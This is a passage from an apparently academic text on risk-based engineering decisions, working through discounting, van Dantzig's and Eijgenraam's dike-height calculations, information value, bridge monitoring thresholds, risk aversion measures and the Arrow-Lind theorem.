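Raising a dike can also make a flood worse. Eijgenraam assumes that when a river floods an area, the water rises until it can flow out over the lowest point of the dike, so a higher dike holds more water in. If each extra metre divides the flood probability by 13.5 but raises the damage by 22%, it divides the expected loss by only 11. Using the same failure cost for the old and new dikes would overstate the benefit.

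### Discounting

An owner usually pays for a measure now, while the losses it prevents are spread over decades. Discounting converts future sums into present values. At a discount rate r, a loss of €1 in t years has a present value of 1/(1 + r)^t euros. At 2%, this is 82 cents for a loss in ten years and 14 cents for a loss in a hundred years.

For an expected loss that is the same every year for n years, adding up these terms gives the factor

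(1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r.

For 100 years at 2%, the factor is 43.1, so an expected loss of €1,000 a year has a present value of €43,100. If the loss continued forever, the factor would be 1/r, or 50, so the first 100 years account for 86% of the total.

The earlier structure with an expected loss of €2,000 a year has fifty years of service ahead. Whether its owner should buy the €40,000 measure that removes the risk depends on the discount rate:

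| Discount rate | Factor for 50 years | Present value of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0 | €100,000 |
| 2% | 31.4 | €62,800 |
| 3% | 25.7 | €51,500 |
| 4% | 21.5 | €43,000 |
| 5% | 18.3 | €36,500 |

The measure is worth its cost at 4% but not at 5%. These are real rates, which leave out inflation, so the analyst should state the losses in today's prices.

Governments set a discount rate for their own projects. In autumn 2026 the UK lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, the first significant change in a quarter of a century (University of York, 2026). At a flat rate, this raises the present value of a constant yearly loss over 100 years from 27.7 to 31.6 times the yearly loss, so protection against it is worth about 14% more.

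The change follows Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026). The old rate consisted of 0.5% for impatience, 2% because people in the future will probably be richer and need an extra pound less, and 1% for the risk of catastrophe. Freeman and Groom revise these parts and compare the result with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidelines. They arrive at 2% for risk-free benefits, plus 1% because the benefits of most public projects are largest when the economy is doing well.

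It's unclear whether this extra 1% should apply to flood defences. Eijgenraam thinks the benefits of dikes rise with economic growth, because a richer country has more to protect. But Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of only 1.5% for projects whose benefits are greatest when society is in severe decline, such as preparation for pandemics. Protection against a flood that would cause a national crisis seems closer to that category. At a flat 1.5%, the factor for 100 years is 51.6, almost two-thirds higher than at 3%.

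Discounting can lead to double counting in two more ways. An analyst can allow for a project's risk by lowering the expected benefits or by raising the discount rate, but doing both counts the risk twice. The second way involves health benefits, which the UK used to discount at a special rate of 1.5%. Freeman and Groom recommend converting them into money in the year they occur and then discounting at the ordinary rate of 3.5%. If the money value of health grows by 2% a year, this gives almost the same result as the old method. Using the growing value with the special rate would count the growth twice.

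Any constant positive discount rate reduces the present value of a loss to almost nothing if the loss is far enough in the future. At 2% a year, a loss in a thousand years is divided by about 400 million.

### Van Dantzig's dike calculation

On 1 February 1953, a storm flood in the southwestern Netherlands killed more than 1,800 people and broke the dikes in 67 places. The government appointed the Delta Commission to prevent another such flood, and the commission asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam for help. Van Dantzig's paper describes the method the centre developed for choosing the height of a dike.

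Until a few decades earlier, engineers had built dikes to withstand the highest flood on record. Statistical studies then found no practical upper limit to the height of a flood. Any dike can therefore fail, and making it higher only makes failure less likely. The calculation finds the height at which the cost of the dike and the remaining expected loss have the smallest total:

1. *Flood probability.* At Hook of Holland, the yearly probability that the sea exceeds a given level falls exponentially with that level. If the present dike has a flood probability of p0 per year, raising it by X metres lowers this to p0 · e^(−αX).
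2. *Loss.* If the sea rises above the dike, everything behind it is lost, with a total value V. Otherwise there is no loss.
3. *Discounted losses.* The expected loss per year is p0 · V · e^(−αX). At an interest rate of δ per cent, its present value over an unlimited period is 100 · p0 · V · e^(−αX) / δ.
4. *Building cost.* Raising the dike costs I0 + kX, where I0 is a fixed cost and k is the cost per metre.
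5. *Minimum.* The total cost is lowest when one more centimetre of dike costs exactly as much as it saves in discounted losses:

k = 100 · p0 · V · α · e^(−αX) / δ.

Solving for X gives

X = (1/α) · ln(100 · p0 · V · α / (δ · k)).

Van Dantzig's figures for Central Holland are p0 = 0.0038, V = 10 billion guilders, α = 2.6 per metre and k = 42 million guilders per metre. For δ he uses 2, the interest rate minus the rate at which wealth grows. Subtracting the growth rate is a simple way to allow for the rising value of the goods behind the dike. The expression inside the logarithm comes to 117.6, its logarithm is 4.77, and X is 1.83 metres.

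The table shows how the costs change with the height, leaving out the fixed cost (money in millions of guilders):

| Raising | Flood probability per year | Discounted losses | Building cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 1 in 263 | 1,900 | 0 | 1,900 |
| 1.00 m | 1 in 3,500 | 141 | 42 | 183 |
| 1.50 m | 1 in 13,000 | 38 | 63 | 101 |
| 1.83 m | 1 in 31,000 | 16 | 77 | 93 |
| 2.10 m | 1 in 62,000 | 8 | 88 | 96 |
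| 2.50 m | 1 in 175,000 | 3 | 105 | 108 |

The fixed cost has no effect on the best height, but it could make doing nothing the better choice, so the analyst also has to check the total. Eijgenraam puts the fixed cost at 61.7 million guilders. Including this, the best dike costs about 155 million in total, compared with 1,900 million for leaving the dike alone.

The total cost changes little near the minimum. Raising the dike by 2.10 metres, 27 centimetres more than the optimum, adds 3 million guilders to the total cost and halves the flood probability. Raising it by 27 centimetres less than the optimum would add about 5 million and double the probability. If the inputs are uncertain, building somewhat too high is therefore cheaper than building somewhat too low.

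The flood probability at the best height is

p = δ · k / (100 · α · V).

The flood probability worth accepting does not depend on how safe the old dike was. It is inversely proportional to V, the value of the goods, so doubling V halves it. With α = 2.6, each additional 27 centimetres of dike height halves the flood probability, so doubling V adds only 27 centimetres to the height. Halving the interest rate has the same effect. Even a large error in V therefore has little effect on the height, although it changes the flood probability in inverse proportion.

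Van Dantzig's fuller model also includes the slow sinking of the land and dikes relative to the sea. He assumes a metre per century in the worst case, with work every 75 years to restore the lost height. Sinking adds about 34 centimetres to the first raising, and doubling V to cover lives and other non-material values adds the 27 centimetres already mentioned. He arrives at 6.73 metres, up from the existing level of 4.25 metres. Eijgenraam repeats the calculation and gets 4 centimetres less, probably because of rounding. Van Dantzig's result uses pessimistic values for all the inputs at once, so he considers about 6 metres sufficiently safe.

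The politicians chose a lower standard. TU Delft's *Optimization Example* uses the Delta Commission's figures to calculate an optimal flood probability of 1 in 125,000 per year, but the law required only that dikes withstand water levels with a probability of 1 in 10,000. According to Eijgenraam, one reason was the commission's guess that the true flood probability would be 12.5 times lower than the probability of exceeding the design level, and so exactly 1 in 125,000. Later studies did not support this guess. River dikes designed for water levels with a probability of 1 in 1,250 often had a failure probability of around 1 in 100, because the soil in or under a dike can give way before the water reaches the top.

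### Human lives and "ideal values"

V covers only material losses. Van Dantzig also wants to allow for human lives and "ideal values", such as cultural goods. He considers basing the value of a life on what the state already spends to prevent deaths at railway crossings or in factories, but finds that it spends a great deal in a few cases that catch the public imagination and refuses small sums elsewhere that could save many people. He does not want to make the average of these amounts a norm.

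Instead, he proposes multiplying V by a factor that covers lives and a further benefit he calls "control". People would rather spend a million guilders on a dike than lose a million in a flood, because a flood also brings disorder, disease and shock, and may come at the worst possible time. In the calculation above, he sets the factor at 2. He admits that this choice is more or less arbitrary and argues that the responsible authorities should make it, since neither mathematics nor economics can determine it. He adds that part of the decision is already hidden in the values chosen for the poorly known inputs.

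To test the factor, van Dantzig applies it to the flood of 1953. Doubling the material loss of 1.5 to 2 billion guilders would value the roughly 1,800 deaths at that same amount. He mistakenly gives the result as about 100,000 guilders per death. Dividing 1.5 to 2 billion by 1,800 gives between 830,000 and 1.1 million guilders.

The slip affects his argument, because he thought even 100,000 guilders per death was far more than would be acceptable as a general norm, and a factor of 2 is about ten times more generous than he realised. Valuing each death at 100,000 guilders would have required a factor of only about 1.1 and raised the dike by some 4 centimetres. This supports his other remark that any acceptable price for a life would make a barely perceptible difference to the height. The case for the extra 27 centimetres therefore has to rest mostly on the other things the factor covers, or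 on a much higher value of life than he had in mind.

### Doubts about the average loss

Van Dantzig also questions whether an authority should minimise the average loss. The average ignores how widely the possible losses are spread. It suits an insurer with thousands of similar policies, whose good and bad years even out, but a country does not face many comparable disasters. He keeps the average mainly because it simplifies the analysis.

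He also worries about the size of the loss. If a flood covers a small area, the rest of the country can pay to reclaim the land and house the people. Beyond some size, there may be too few resources left to do so, and the loss would jump. Nobody could say what that size is, so the calculation leaves out the jump.

The discount rate also troubles him. He finds it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one haphazardly chosen moment. In his formula, raising the rate from 2 to 4 percent would double the acceptable flood probability.

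### Eijgenraam's correction

Under Van Dantzig's plan, the authority returns the flood probability to the same value each time it restores the dike. Eijgenraam shows that this cannot be the best policy for a growing economy. If the wealth behind the dike grows by 2% a year, a flood after 75 years would destroy about 4.5 times as much as a flood today. With an unchanged flood probability, the expected yearly loss would grow by the same factor, while raising the dike would cost no more than before, so at some point a higher dike must become worth its cost.

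Subtracting growth from the interest rate doesn't solve this problem. It makes the first dike raising large enough to allow for all future growth, and the later ones only make up for sinking. But an authority that reapplied van Dantzig's formula after 75 years would find that it should allow for growth again.

In Eijgenraam's solution, the expected yearly loss stays between two fixed bounds. It rises as the country grows richer and the dike sinks relative to the sea. When it reaches the upper bound, the authority raises the dike by enough to bring it down to the lower bound, and then waits again. For Central Holland, with van Dantzig's inputs, the two policies compare as follows:

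| | van Dantzig | Eijgenraam |
|---|---|---|
| First raising | 2.44 m | 2.36 m |
| Each later raising | 0.75 m | 1.29 m |
| Years between raisings | 75 | 73 |

The first raising is slightly smaller because it no longer has to cover all future growth, and the later ones are much larger.

The authority should build when the interest saved by postponing the work for a year equals the reduction in expected loss that the work would bring that year. The interest is calculated on the full cost, including the fixed cost. A standard raising of 1.29 metres costs about 116 million guilders, and 4% of that is 4.6 million a year. In 1953 the upper bound corresponded to a flood probability of 1 in 4,150 and the lower bound to 1 in 120,000. With V doubled to 20 billion guilders, the expected losses at these bounds are 4.8 million and 0.2 million a year, a difference of 4.6 million. The actual dike had an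 expected loss of 76 million a year, so the work was long overdue.

This rule is stricter than the usual cost-benefit test, which a project passes if the present value of its benefits exceeds that of its costs. When losses grow every year, a dike can pass the usual test decades before the best time to build it.

If the bounds on the expected loss are fixed, the acceptable flood probability has to fall as wealth grows. After 73 years of growth at 2%, the upper bound would correspond to about 1 in 18,000 instead of 1 in 4,150. A law that fixes a flood probability will therefore become too lax unless the government revises it. The bounds stay constant only if raising the dike always costs the same, and they rise if the work becomes more expensive as the dike gets higher.

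Later economic growth also exposed a weakness in van Dantzig's formula. Over the following fifty years, the Dutch economy grew by roughly 3.8% a year, almost as fast as the 4% interest rate. The formula divides by the difference, which is only 0.2%, so it makes the first raising far too large. Eijgenraam's method avoids this problem and gives a first raising of 2.33 metres, because slower sea-level rise almost offset the faster growth.

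*Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* (Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017) applied an improved model to every dike ring in the Netherlands, and the Dutch government accepted the resulting standards.

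## Choosing an action and testing the choice

Once every option has an expected loss and an action cost, choosing takes only a subtraction. But the inputs are estimates, so an analyst should also find out how wrong they would have to be to change the choice, and what more accurate estimates would be worth.

### Three protection systems

Straub and colleagues work through a hypothetical choice between three protection systems. Their mean capacities are 10, 12 and 14, in the same unit as the load, and each capacity is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest load during the period is random and averages about 8. Its typical level depends on a parameter M, which is also uncertain and has a mean of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

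The damage is the excess of the load over the capacity times a cost factor, estimated at €30 million per unit. If the capacity is 12, a load of 12.5 does €15 million of damage and a load of 14 does €60 million. Averaging over all the uncertainties gives these results, in millions of euros:

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action cost | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| Expected loss | 5.31 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
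| Expected utility | −18.31 | −15.84 | −17.12 |

System 2 has the highest expected utility. Moving from system 1 to system 2 costs €2 million and prevents €4.47 million of expected loss. Moving from system 2 to system 3 costs another €2 million but prevents only €0.72 million of expected loss.

The failure cost therefore varies between systems, whereas the basic formula treats it as fixed. The average damage given failure is roughly €35 million for system 1 and €30 million for system 3, because overloads tend to be larger when the system is weak. Using €30 million for every system would underestimate system 1's expected loss, at about €4.5 million, but would lead to the same choice.

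### How wrong can the inputs be?

All three expected losses are proportional to the cost factor, so it is easy to test whether an error in that factor would change the choice. Suppose the factor's true mean is f times the estimate. System 2 is better than system 1 if 4.47 · f is more than 2, and better than system 3 if 0.72 · f is less than 2. It stays the best choice for f between about 0.45 and 2.8, or from €13 million to €83 million per unit of excess load. These limits are the failure costs at which system 2 breaks even with system 1 and system 3, respectively.

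The choice is more sensitive to errors in the action costs, especially errors that affect only one option. System 2 is only €1.28 million better than system 3, so system 3 would be the best choice if system 2 alone cost 9% more. But if all three prices rose by the same percentage, system 2 would stay the best choice until they had more than doubled.

The choice is also sensitive to M. System 1 is best if M is below about 7, and system 3 is best if M is above about 9. The lower limit is only half a standard deviation below the estimate, so there is a 31% chance that M is below it.

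### Information value

Knowing that an input could change the choice doesn't tell the owner how much to spend on learning it. For this, the analyst can calculate its information value:

1. Find the best option on present knowledge, here system 2.
2. Take one possible value of the input and find the best option if that value were known to be true.
3. Calculate how much better this option would be than the original choice. If the choice stays the same, the gain is zero.
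4. Repeat this for all possible values of the input and average the gains, weighted by probability.

For the cost factor, with a standard deviation of €10 million, there is only about a 1% chance of a value that would change the choice. When that happens, the change saves about €200,000 on average. The information value is therefore about 0.01 × €200,000 = €2,000. The other inputs vary widely in how much they are worth learning:

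| Input | What would change the choice | Chance of a change | Information value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of system 1 | Above about 10.3: choose system 1 | 36% | €459,000 |
| Load parameter M | Below about 7: choose system 1; above about 9: choose system 3 | 37% | €336,000 |
| Capacity of system 2 | Below about 10.6: choose system 3 | 7% | €81,000 |
| Cost factor | Below about €13 million: choose system 1 | 1% | €2,000 |
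| Capacity of system 3 | Nothing | 0% | €0 |

Learning the capacity of system 3 has no value. Even if the system could never fail, it would cost €17 million, which is more than system 2's expected total cost of €15.84 million.

The owner would reject system 1 on present knowledge, but its capacity is the most valuable input to learn. If system 1 turned out to be strong enough, the owner could choose it and save €2 million on the action cost. An analyst who studied only the losses under system 2 would miss this, because those losses don't depend on system 1's capacity.

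The same steps give the value of the load test mentioned earlier, for the structure whose owner can remove the risk for €40,000. The test has a 61% chance of showing that the measure is not worth its cost. The owner would then save €40,000 and accept an expected loss averaging about €15,000, for a net gain of about €25,000. A test that reveals the mean resistance exactly is therefore worth about 0.61 × €25,000, or €15,000.

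Real tests are less exact, so an information value is the most a study of that input can be worth. Straub and colleagues also calculate the value of limited data. In their example, each additional load measurement improves the estimate of M, and the value of the measurements rises towards a limit of €336,000.

If the owner could order any capacity instead of choosing from three systems, the best mean capacity would be 11.9, and the information value of the cost factor would rise from €2,000 to €61,000. The value rises because even a small change in the cost factor then moves the best capacity a little, while most changes leave the choice among three systems as it is.

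### What could better knowledge be worth in total?

The value of knowing everything in advance, which is €2.3 million in the three-system example, could serve as a total to compare the individual values with, but most of it comes from the future load. Knowing the load alone would be worth €1.88 million, because an owner who knew the highest load in advance would buy the cheapest system that could withstand it.

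Nobody can know the future load, so this total is misleading. An owner who relied on it might pay €1.5 million for a research programme that could never recover its cost. Straub and colleagues recommend using the value of a perfect model instead, which assumes that the owner knows all the epistemic inputs but the load remains random. This value is €0.92 million, and learning system 1's capacity would provide about half of it.

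The separate information values in the table add up to €0.88 million, slightly less than the value of learning all the inputs together. In other cases the sum can be too high, or much too low. Suppose a measure has an expected net benefit of €15,000, and each of two unknown inputs is equally likely to raise or lower this by €10,000. Learning only one input is worth nothing, because the expected benefit would still be at least €5,000 and the choice would not change. Learning both is worth €1,250, because there is a one-in-four chance that both are unfavourable, and knowing this would avoid a loss of €5,000.

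### A flood basin on the Danube

Bavaria plans nine flood basins along the Danube. In an extreme flood, the authorities would let water into them to relieve the dikes. According to the state government's answer in the Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 07.07.2026* (2026), the basins' planned costs range from €42 million to €156 million and total about €750 million. Only the cheapest, at Riedensheim, is finished.

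The Technical University of Munich (TUM) is studying whether such basins are worth their cost, individually and in combination, with funding from the Bavarian environment agency. According to TUM's project page, *Cost-benefit analysis for flood polders at the Danube river*, dike breaches are rare and poorly understood, so the model simulates them at random. Straub and colleagues use an intermediate version of the model for a hypothetical decision about a single basin, so their results don't show whether any of the nine is worth its cost.

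The model has 14 factors with epistemic uncertainty. Straub and colleagues draw 200 sets of values for them and average the damage over 3,600 simulations for each set. Floods large enough to matter occur about once in fifty years. The results imply that the basin would prevent about €56 million of damage per flood, or €1.1 million per year on average. Over 100 years at a discount rate of 2%, these savings have a present value of €48.5 million. The basin costs €41.8 million to build and maintain, so the net benefit is about €6.8 million (the published figures are rounded).

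Straub and colleagues report the information value of three of the factors. Learning the size of indirect damage relative to direct damage would be worth the most, up to €215,000. Learning the height of the dike crests would be worth only €200, and learning a coefficient for the flow through a breach would be worth nothing. If a study of indirect damage would cost €500,000, the authority should decide without the study, because it would cost more than the information is worth.

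The discount rate has a large effect on these results:

| Discount rate | Expected net benefit | Value of learning the indirect damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €27.7 million | Almost zero |
| 2% | €6.8 million | €215,000 |
| About 2.5% | About zero | At its highest |

At 1%, the basin is such a good investment that no plausible figure for indirect damage would make the authority reject it. Near 2.5%, building and not building are about equally good, so even slightly unfavourable information would change the decision. Friedli and colleagues find the same pattern in a simple example with a failure probability of 0.007 and a failure cost of 1,000,000. The owner should switch from acting to doing nothing when the action cost rises above 7,000. Measuring the resistance is most valuable at about that point, where its value reaches 4,900.

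Many engineers measure sensitivity differently, with the first-order Sobol' index, which is the share of the variance in a result that one input explains. The index for indirect damage is 0.34 whatever the discount rate. It correctly shows that indirect damage has a large effect on the estimated net benefit, but it doesn't show whether that effect could change the decision.

The discount rate has no information value, because it is a policy choice that nobody can measure. At 3%, the UK's new headline rate, the basin would lose roughly €6 million if its cost stayed the same. More research on floods might not settle a disagreement between people who prefer 2% and those who prefer 3%.

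### Decisions that repeat

Once an authority has built a basin, it has to decide in every large flood whether to use it. At Riedensheim, the authority may use the basin if the forecast peak flow at Ingolstadt is above 2,200 cubic metres per second. Expected cost can help set such thresholds.

Li and colleagues look for the failure probability at which a manager should close a bridge. If the manager could decide only once, this threshold would be close to the cost-loss model's, which is the cost of closing divided by the cost of failure. But a manager who keeps the bridge open today can still close it next month, with another month of data. Li and colleagues therefore simulate many possible futures, add up the costs under each candidate threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest average cost. They repeat the calculation whenever new monitoring data arrive.

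The test case is a steel bridge in Sweden with a cracked member. Near the damage, the best threshold is a failure probability of about 0.00062. Updating the threshold gives an expected cost of €1.287 million, compared with €3.31 million for a fixed threshold. It also leads to a warning in month 24, at least 50 months earlier than the fixed threshold does. However, the calculation used measurements taken after each decision, which a manager would not have had at the time. The saving is also a model estimate, since nobody managed the bridge under both rules.

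The second test, on a cable-stayed bridge in China, used forecasts instead. In month 53, the method issued a warning for a damaged cable, before inspectors found broken wires in the sixth year. It issued none for a healthy cable nearby. The result is encouraging, but two cables are too few to show how often the method would give false alarms.

The thresholds depend heavily on the costs. If deaths and rebuilding cost more relative to detours and delays, the best threshold is lower, so the manager should close the bridge sooner. Li and colleagues therefore don't recommend their thresholds for other bridges.

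*A framework for quantifying the value of vibration-based structural health monitoring* (Kamariotis, Chatzi and Straub, 2022) simulates inspection and repair decisions for a bridge over fifty years. Failure costs €50 million, a repair €600,000 and an inspection €20,000. In addition to routine inspections every five years, the best rule is to inspect the bridge when its estimated failure rate reaches 0.0005 per year and to repair it when the rate reaches 0.001.

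A cost-loss calculation for a single year would delay the repair until the failure rate reached €600,000 / €50 million = 0.012. This threshold is twelve times too high because a repair reduces the risk for many years.

Kamariotis and colleagues also calculate what permanent sensors would be worth on this bridge. The sensors replace routine inspections and give the owner a continuous estimate of the damage, which lowers the expected lifetime cost by about €111,000. They consider this an upper limit because it assumes the sensors never stop working and the owner trusts them completely. The owner should install the sensors only if they cost less than this over their lifetime.

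### Reducing the computing effort

Calculating the value of a measurement can take a lot of computing time, because the analyst has to update the failure probability and find the best action again for each possible result. If only rare results would change the choice, most of these calculations add nothing to the estimated value, and the estimate depends on those few results.

Friedli and colleagues compare ways to estimate the value of a measurement reliably from fewer simulated results. One formula averages the gain from changing the choice, and the other subtracts the average cost with the measurement from the expected cost without it. Both have the same exact answer, but their random errors differ, and which is more accurate depends on the problem. A weighted combination of the two is usually safe.

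Another approach, importance sampling, chooses the most important results more often and then corrects for this. In an example with a growing crack, failure costs 1,000,000 and a measurement is worth about 1,000. Estimates of that value from 100 ordinary random samples have a standard deviation of 1,821, so a single estimate is useless. Importance sampling reduces the standard deviation to 188. Ordinary sampling would need more than 9,000 samples to be as precise.

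Importance sampling helped much less in another example, which concerned the stability of a slope. All the tests used synthetic data and allowed only two actions, doing nothing or removing the risk entirely. They also assumed that the failure probabilities were accurate, though estimating them accurately is often the hardest part in practice.

### Signs of a fragile choice

A choice is fragile if a modest and plausible change in the inputs would reverse it. The clearest sign is a break-even value well inside an input's plausible range, as with M in the three-system example. Another sign is that the best option's lead over the next best is small compared with the random error of the simulation. If the net benefit of a measure has a standard deviation of €20 million between model runs, the average of 200 runs has a standard error of about €1.4 million, so a lead of €1 million could be due to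 chance.

A low information value can mislead, because it depends on how much uncertainty the analyst assumes, and an overconfident analyst may conclude that there is nothing worth learning. In the three-system example, the cost factor has a standard deviation of €10 million and an information value of €2,000. If the standard deviation were €20 million, the expected losses and the choice would stay the same, but the information value would be about €90,000.

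Straub and colleagues suggest explaining the effect of an uncertain input to decision-makers by reporting the probability that learning its value would change the choice. People understand this more easily than an information value, and are more likely to accept the uncertainty if the probability is small. But this probability doesn't show how much a wrong choice would cost. If two dike designs have almost the same price and strength, each new measurement may change which one looks better, but the owner would lose little by picking either. If a flood basin and a higher dike have the same expected cost but very different costs in different floods, it may be worth paying for a study before choosing.

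If the next study would cost more than the value of a perfect model, the owner should stop refining the analysis and choose now, even if the choice is fragile.

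## Risk aversion and very large losses

A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of €10,000. A national road agency can reasonably treat the two as equal, because €10 million is a small part of its budget and its losses on thousands of bridges will roughly average out. A family firm with €12 million of assets cannot rely on such averaging, and could sensibly pay well over €10,000 to remove the risk. Large companies can be in the same position if a single project is big enough. *The value of hedging against energy storage uncertainties when designing energy parks* (2025) describes energy firms as typically risk-averse when they invest billions of euros in infrastructure.

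A firm with only €3 million of assets may have the opposite incentive. It can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is €3,000, and its creditors or the victims bear the rest.

### Scoring the size of the loss

People often confuse risk aversion with giving extra weight to small probabilities. In expected utility theory, aversion only changes the score for the loss. With two outcomes and any utility function U,

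EU = (1 − p_F) · U(−c_a) + p_F · U(−c_a − c_F).

Expected utility is linear in p_F, whatever the shape of U. For a risk-averse owner, U falls more and more steeply as losses grow, so losing €10 million is more than ten times as bad as losing €1 million. But halving p_F still halves the expected utility lost to failure, and for a single choice a risk-averse owner needs only the average p_F, just as a risk-neutral one does.

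A common choice for U is exponential utility, in which a loss of x has a utility of −(e^(x/ρ) − 1). The risk tolerance ρ is a sum of money, and a smaller ρ means more aversion. To find the sure loss s that is as bad as a probability p of losing c, set the two utilities equal:

e^(s/ρ) − 1 = p · (e^(c/ρ) − 1).

Solving for s gives

s = ρ · ln(1 + p(e^(c/ρ) − 1)).

*Risk-Averse Decision Making via Quantum Measurement Design* (2026) gives the version for any number of outcomes, under the name of entropic risk. With exponential utility, the analyst can add the action cost to s in euros, as in the basic formula. For p = 0.001 and c = €10 million, the results are:

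| Risk tolerance ρ | Equivalent sure loss | Multiple of the expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (risk-neutral) | €10,000 | 1 |
| €100 million | €10,500 | 1.05 |
| €10 million | €17,000 | 1.7 |
| €5 million | €32,000 | 3.2 |
| €2 million | €275,000 | 27.5 |
| €1 million | €3.1 million | 314 |

If a €40,000 measure would remove the risk, an owner with a risk tolerance (ρ) of €10 million should refuse it, and an owner with a tolerance of €2 million should buy it. When the loss is no more than a tenth of ρ, risk aversion adds at most about 5% to the expected cost, so the basic formula is good enough.

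When the loss is several times ρ, the result depends almost entirely on ρ. Halving ρ from €2 million to €1 million makes the equivalent sure loss eleven times larger. This is a serious weakness, because ρ is hard to measure. One rough method is to find the largest sum for which the owner would accept a coin toss that either wins that sum or loses half of it. If the owner's limit is a toss that wins €2 million or loses €1 million, ρ is about €2 million. But using this value for a loss of €10 million assumes that the utility curve keeps its exponential shape far beyond the €1 million loss the owner considered.

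### Averaging the worst outcomes

Rockafellar and Royset (2015), in *Engineering Decisions under Risk-Averseness*, describe a different approach, which averages only the worst outcomes. The analyst chooses a level α between 0 and 1, ranks the possible costs and averages the worst 1 − α of them. Rockafellar and Royset call this average the superquantile. In finance it is better known as conditional value-at-risk. The €10 million example gives:

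| α | Outcomes in the average | Superquantile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All | €10,000 |
| 0.9 | Worst 10% | €100,000 |
| 0.99 | Worst 1% | €1 million |
| 0.999 | Worst 0.1% | €10 million |

At α = 0.9, the worst tenth of the outcomes includes every failure. One in a hundred of these outcomes is a failure, so the average cost across the worst tenth is €100,000, and the owner should buy the €40,000 measure.

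As long as p_F is below 1 − α, the superquantile of a two-outcome loss is the expected loss divided by 1 − α, so the markup is the same for small and large losses. An owner who used α = 0.9 for every decision would pay up to €10 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing €1,000, although the expected loss is only €1 and losing €1,000 would do the owner no lasting harm. Exponential utility would add almost nothing to that €1. It better describes an owner who fears ruin but doesn't mind small losses.

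Another defect of the superquantile is that it doesn't change when p_F falls but stays above 1 − α. With α = 0.99, an action that lowers the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.02 has no value by this criterion, because failures fill the worst 1% of outcomes both before and after. One remedy is to combine the superquantile with the ordinary average, which *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes* (2026) discusses for electricity grids and reservoirs. With equal weights and α = 0.9, the combined value in the €10 million example is €55,000.

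Superquantiles have a basis in dual utility theory, an alternative to expected utility theory that reweights the probabilities and leaves the money values unchanged. Rockafellar and Royset also show that a risk-neutral owner who doubts the probabilities can arrive at the same number. Suppose the owner thinks the true probability of any outcome could be up to ten times the estimate, and plans for the worst case. The failure probability then rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the expected loss to €100,000, which is the superquantile at α = 0.9. The owner can therefore choose α according to how far off the probabilities might be. But if p_F is already an average over everything the owner is unsure of, multiplying it by ten counts the same doubts twice.

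Setting aside enough money to cover the losses in, say, 99.9% of cases is a simpler way to be cautious, but it can produce absurd results. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) points out that such a limit controls how often losses exceed it but not by how much. The reserve for several structures together can also be far larger than the sum of their separate reserves. One structure with a p_F of 0.001 needs no reserve, because 99.9% of cases bring no loss. With two such independent structures, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.002, so the reserve jumps to €10 million, the cost of one failure.

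The other is to add a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. Rockafellar and Royset give an example in which this makes the better option look worse. Suppose one option has an even chance of saving €2 million, another saves €1 million in the same circumstances, and neither costs or saves anything otherwise. The first option is never worse. But adding two standard deviations to each average cost gives €1 million for the first and €0.5 million for the second, so the second appears cheaper.

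### The buffered failure probability

The same idea applies to physical quantities such as water levels. An ordinary failure probability doesn't show whether a dike fails by a centimetre or a metre. *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) describes the buffered failure probability as the ordinary failure probability plus the probability of near-failure. It includes more near-failures if the failures are severe.

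Suppose the €10 million loss occurs whenever a flood rises above the crest of a dike. Such floods have a probability of 0.001 and peak 10 cm above the crest on average. Floods that peak just below the crest have a probability of 0.001 for every 10 cm of peak height. The buffered failure probability is the total probability of the floods that overtop the dike and just enough of the next highest ones to bring the average peak down to the crest. Here the added floods are those that peak up to 14 cm below the crest, which have a probability of 0.0014, so the buffered failure probability is 0.0024. If the floods that overtop the dike peaked 50 cm above the crest on average, the buffered failure probability would be 0.0042.

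A regulator who allowed a buffered failure probability of up to 0.003 would accept the first dike and reject the second. But if every breach costs €10 million, both dikes have an expected loss of €10,000, and the regulator has no economic reason to treat them differently. If deeper overtopping does more damage, the analyst can include that directly in the failure cost.

The buffered failure probability can also miss differences in severity. If the margin between load and capacity follows a normal distribution, a failure probability of 0.001 always corresponds to a buffered failure probability of 0.0026. A structure whose overloads are typically ten times larger gets the same value if its near-failures are also spread ten times more widely.

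A stronger argument for the buffered failure probability is that it makes optimisation easier. Rockafellar and Royset explain that an ordinary failure probability can change irregularly as the design changes, so a search may stop at a design that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With the buffered version, standard methods can find the best design, provided that the underlying model is well behaved. The buffered failure probability is never lower than the ordinary one, so using it adds some caution.

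### Spreading losses over taxpayers

The best-known argument that governments should be risk-neutral is a theorem that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind published in 1970. If n people share a loss equally, each bears 1/n of it. The extra amount each person would pay to avoid the risk, because of risk aversion, is roughly proportional to the square of their share, so the total for all n people approaches zero as n grows.

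For example, suppose a million taxpayers share the €10 million loss, at €10 each, and each has a risk tolerance of €50,000. Together they would pay about €10,001 to remove the risk, €1 more than the expected loss. A single owner with a risk tolerance of €2 million would pay €275,000.

*The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy* (Gardner, 1979) quotes a passage in which Arrow and Lind attribute their result to sharing each risk among many people, not to pooling projects. The good and bad results of a government's many projects may also offset each other.

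The theorem holds only if people actually share the loss, and if each person's share is small and unrelated to the rest of their income. The loss isn't shared if flood victims receive no compensation, and nobody can divide a death among taxpayers. Hochrainer and Pflug (2009), in *Natural Disaster Risk Bearing Ability of Governments*, compare two disasters. The 2002 floods cost Germany about €9.2 billion in direct losses, and the government raised more than enough money for reconstruction, mainly through taxes. Hurricane Mitch did about $2 billion of direct damage in Honduras, or roughly $320 per person. More than half of the population lived below the poverty line, so extra taxes could not have paid for reconstruction.

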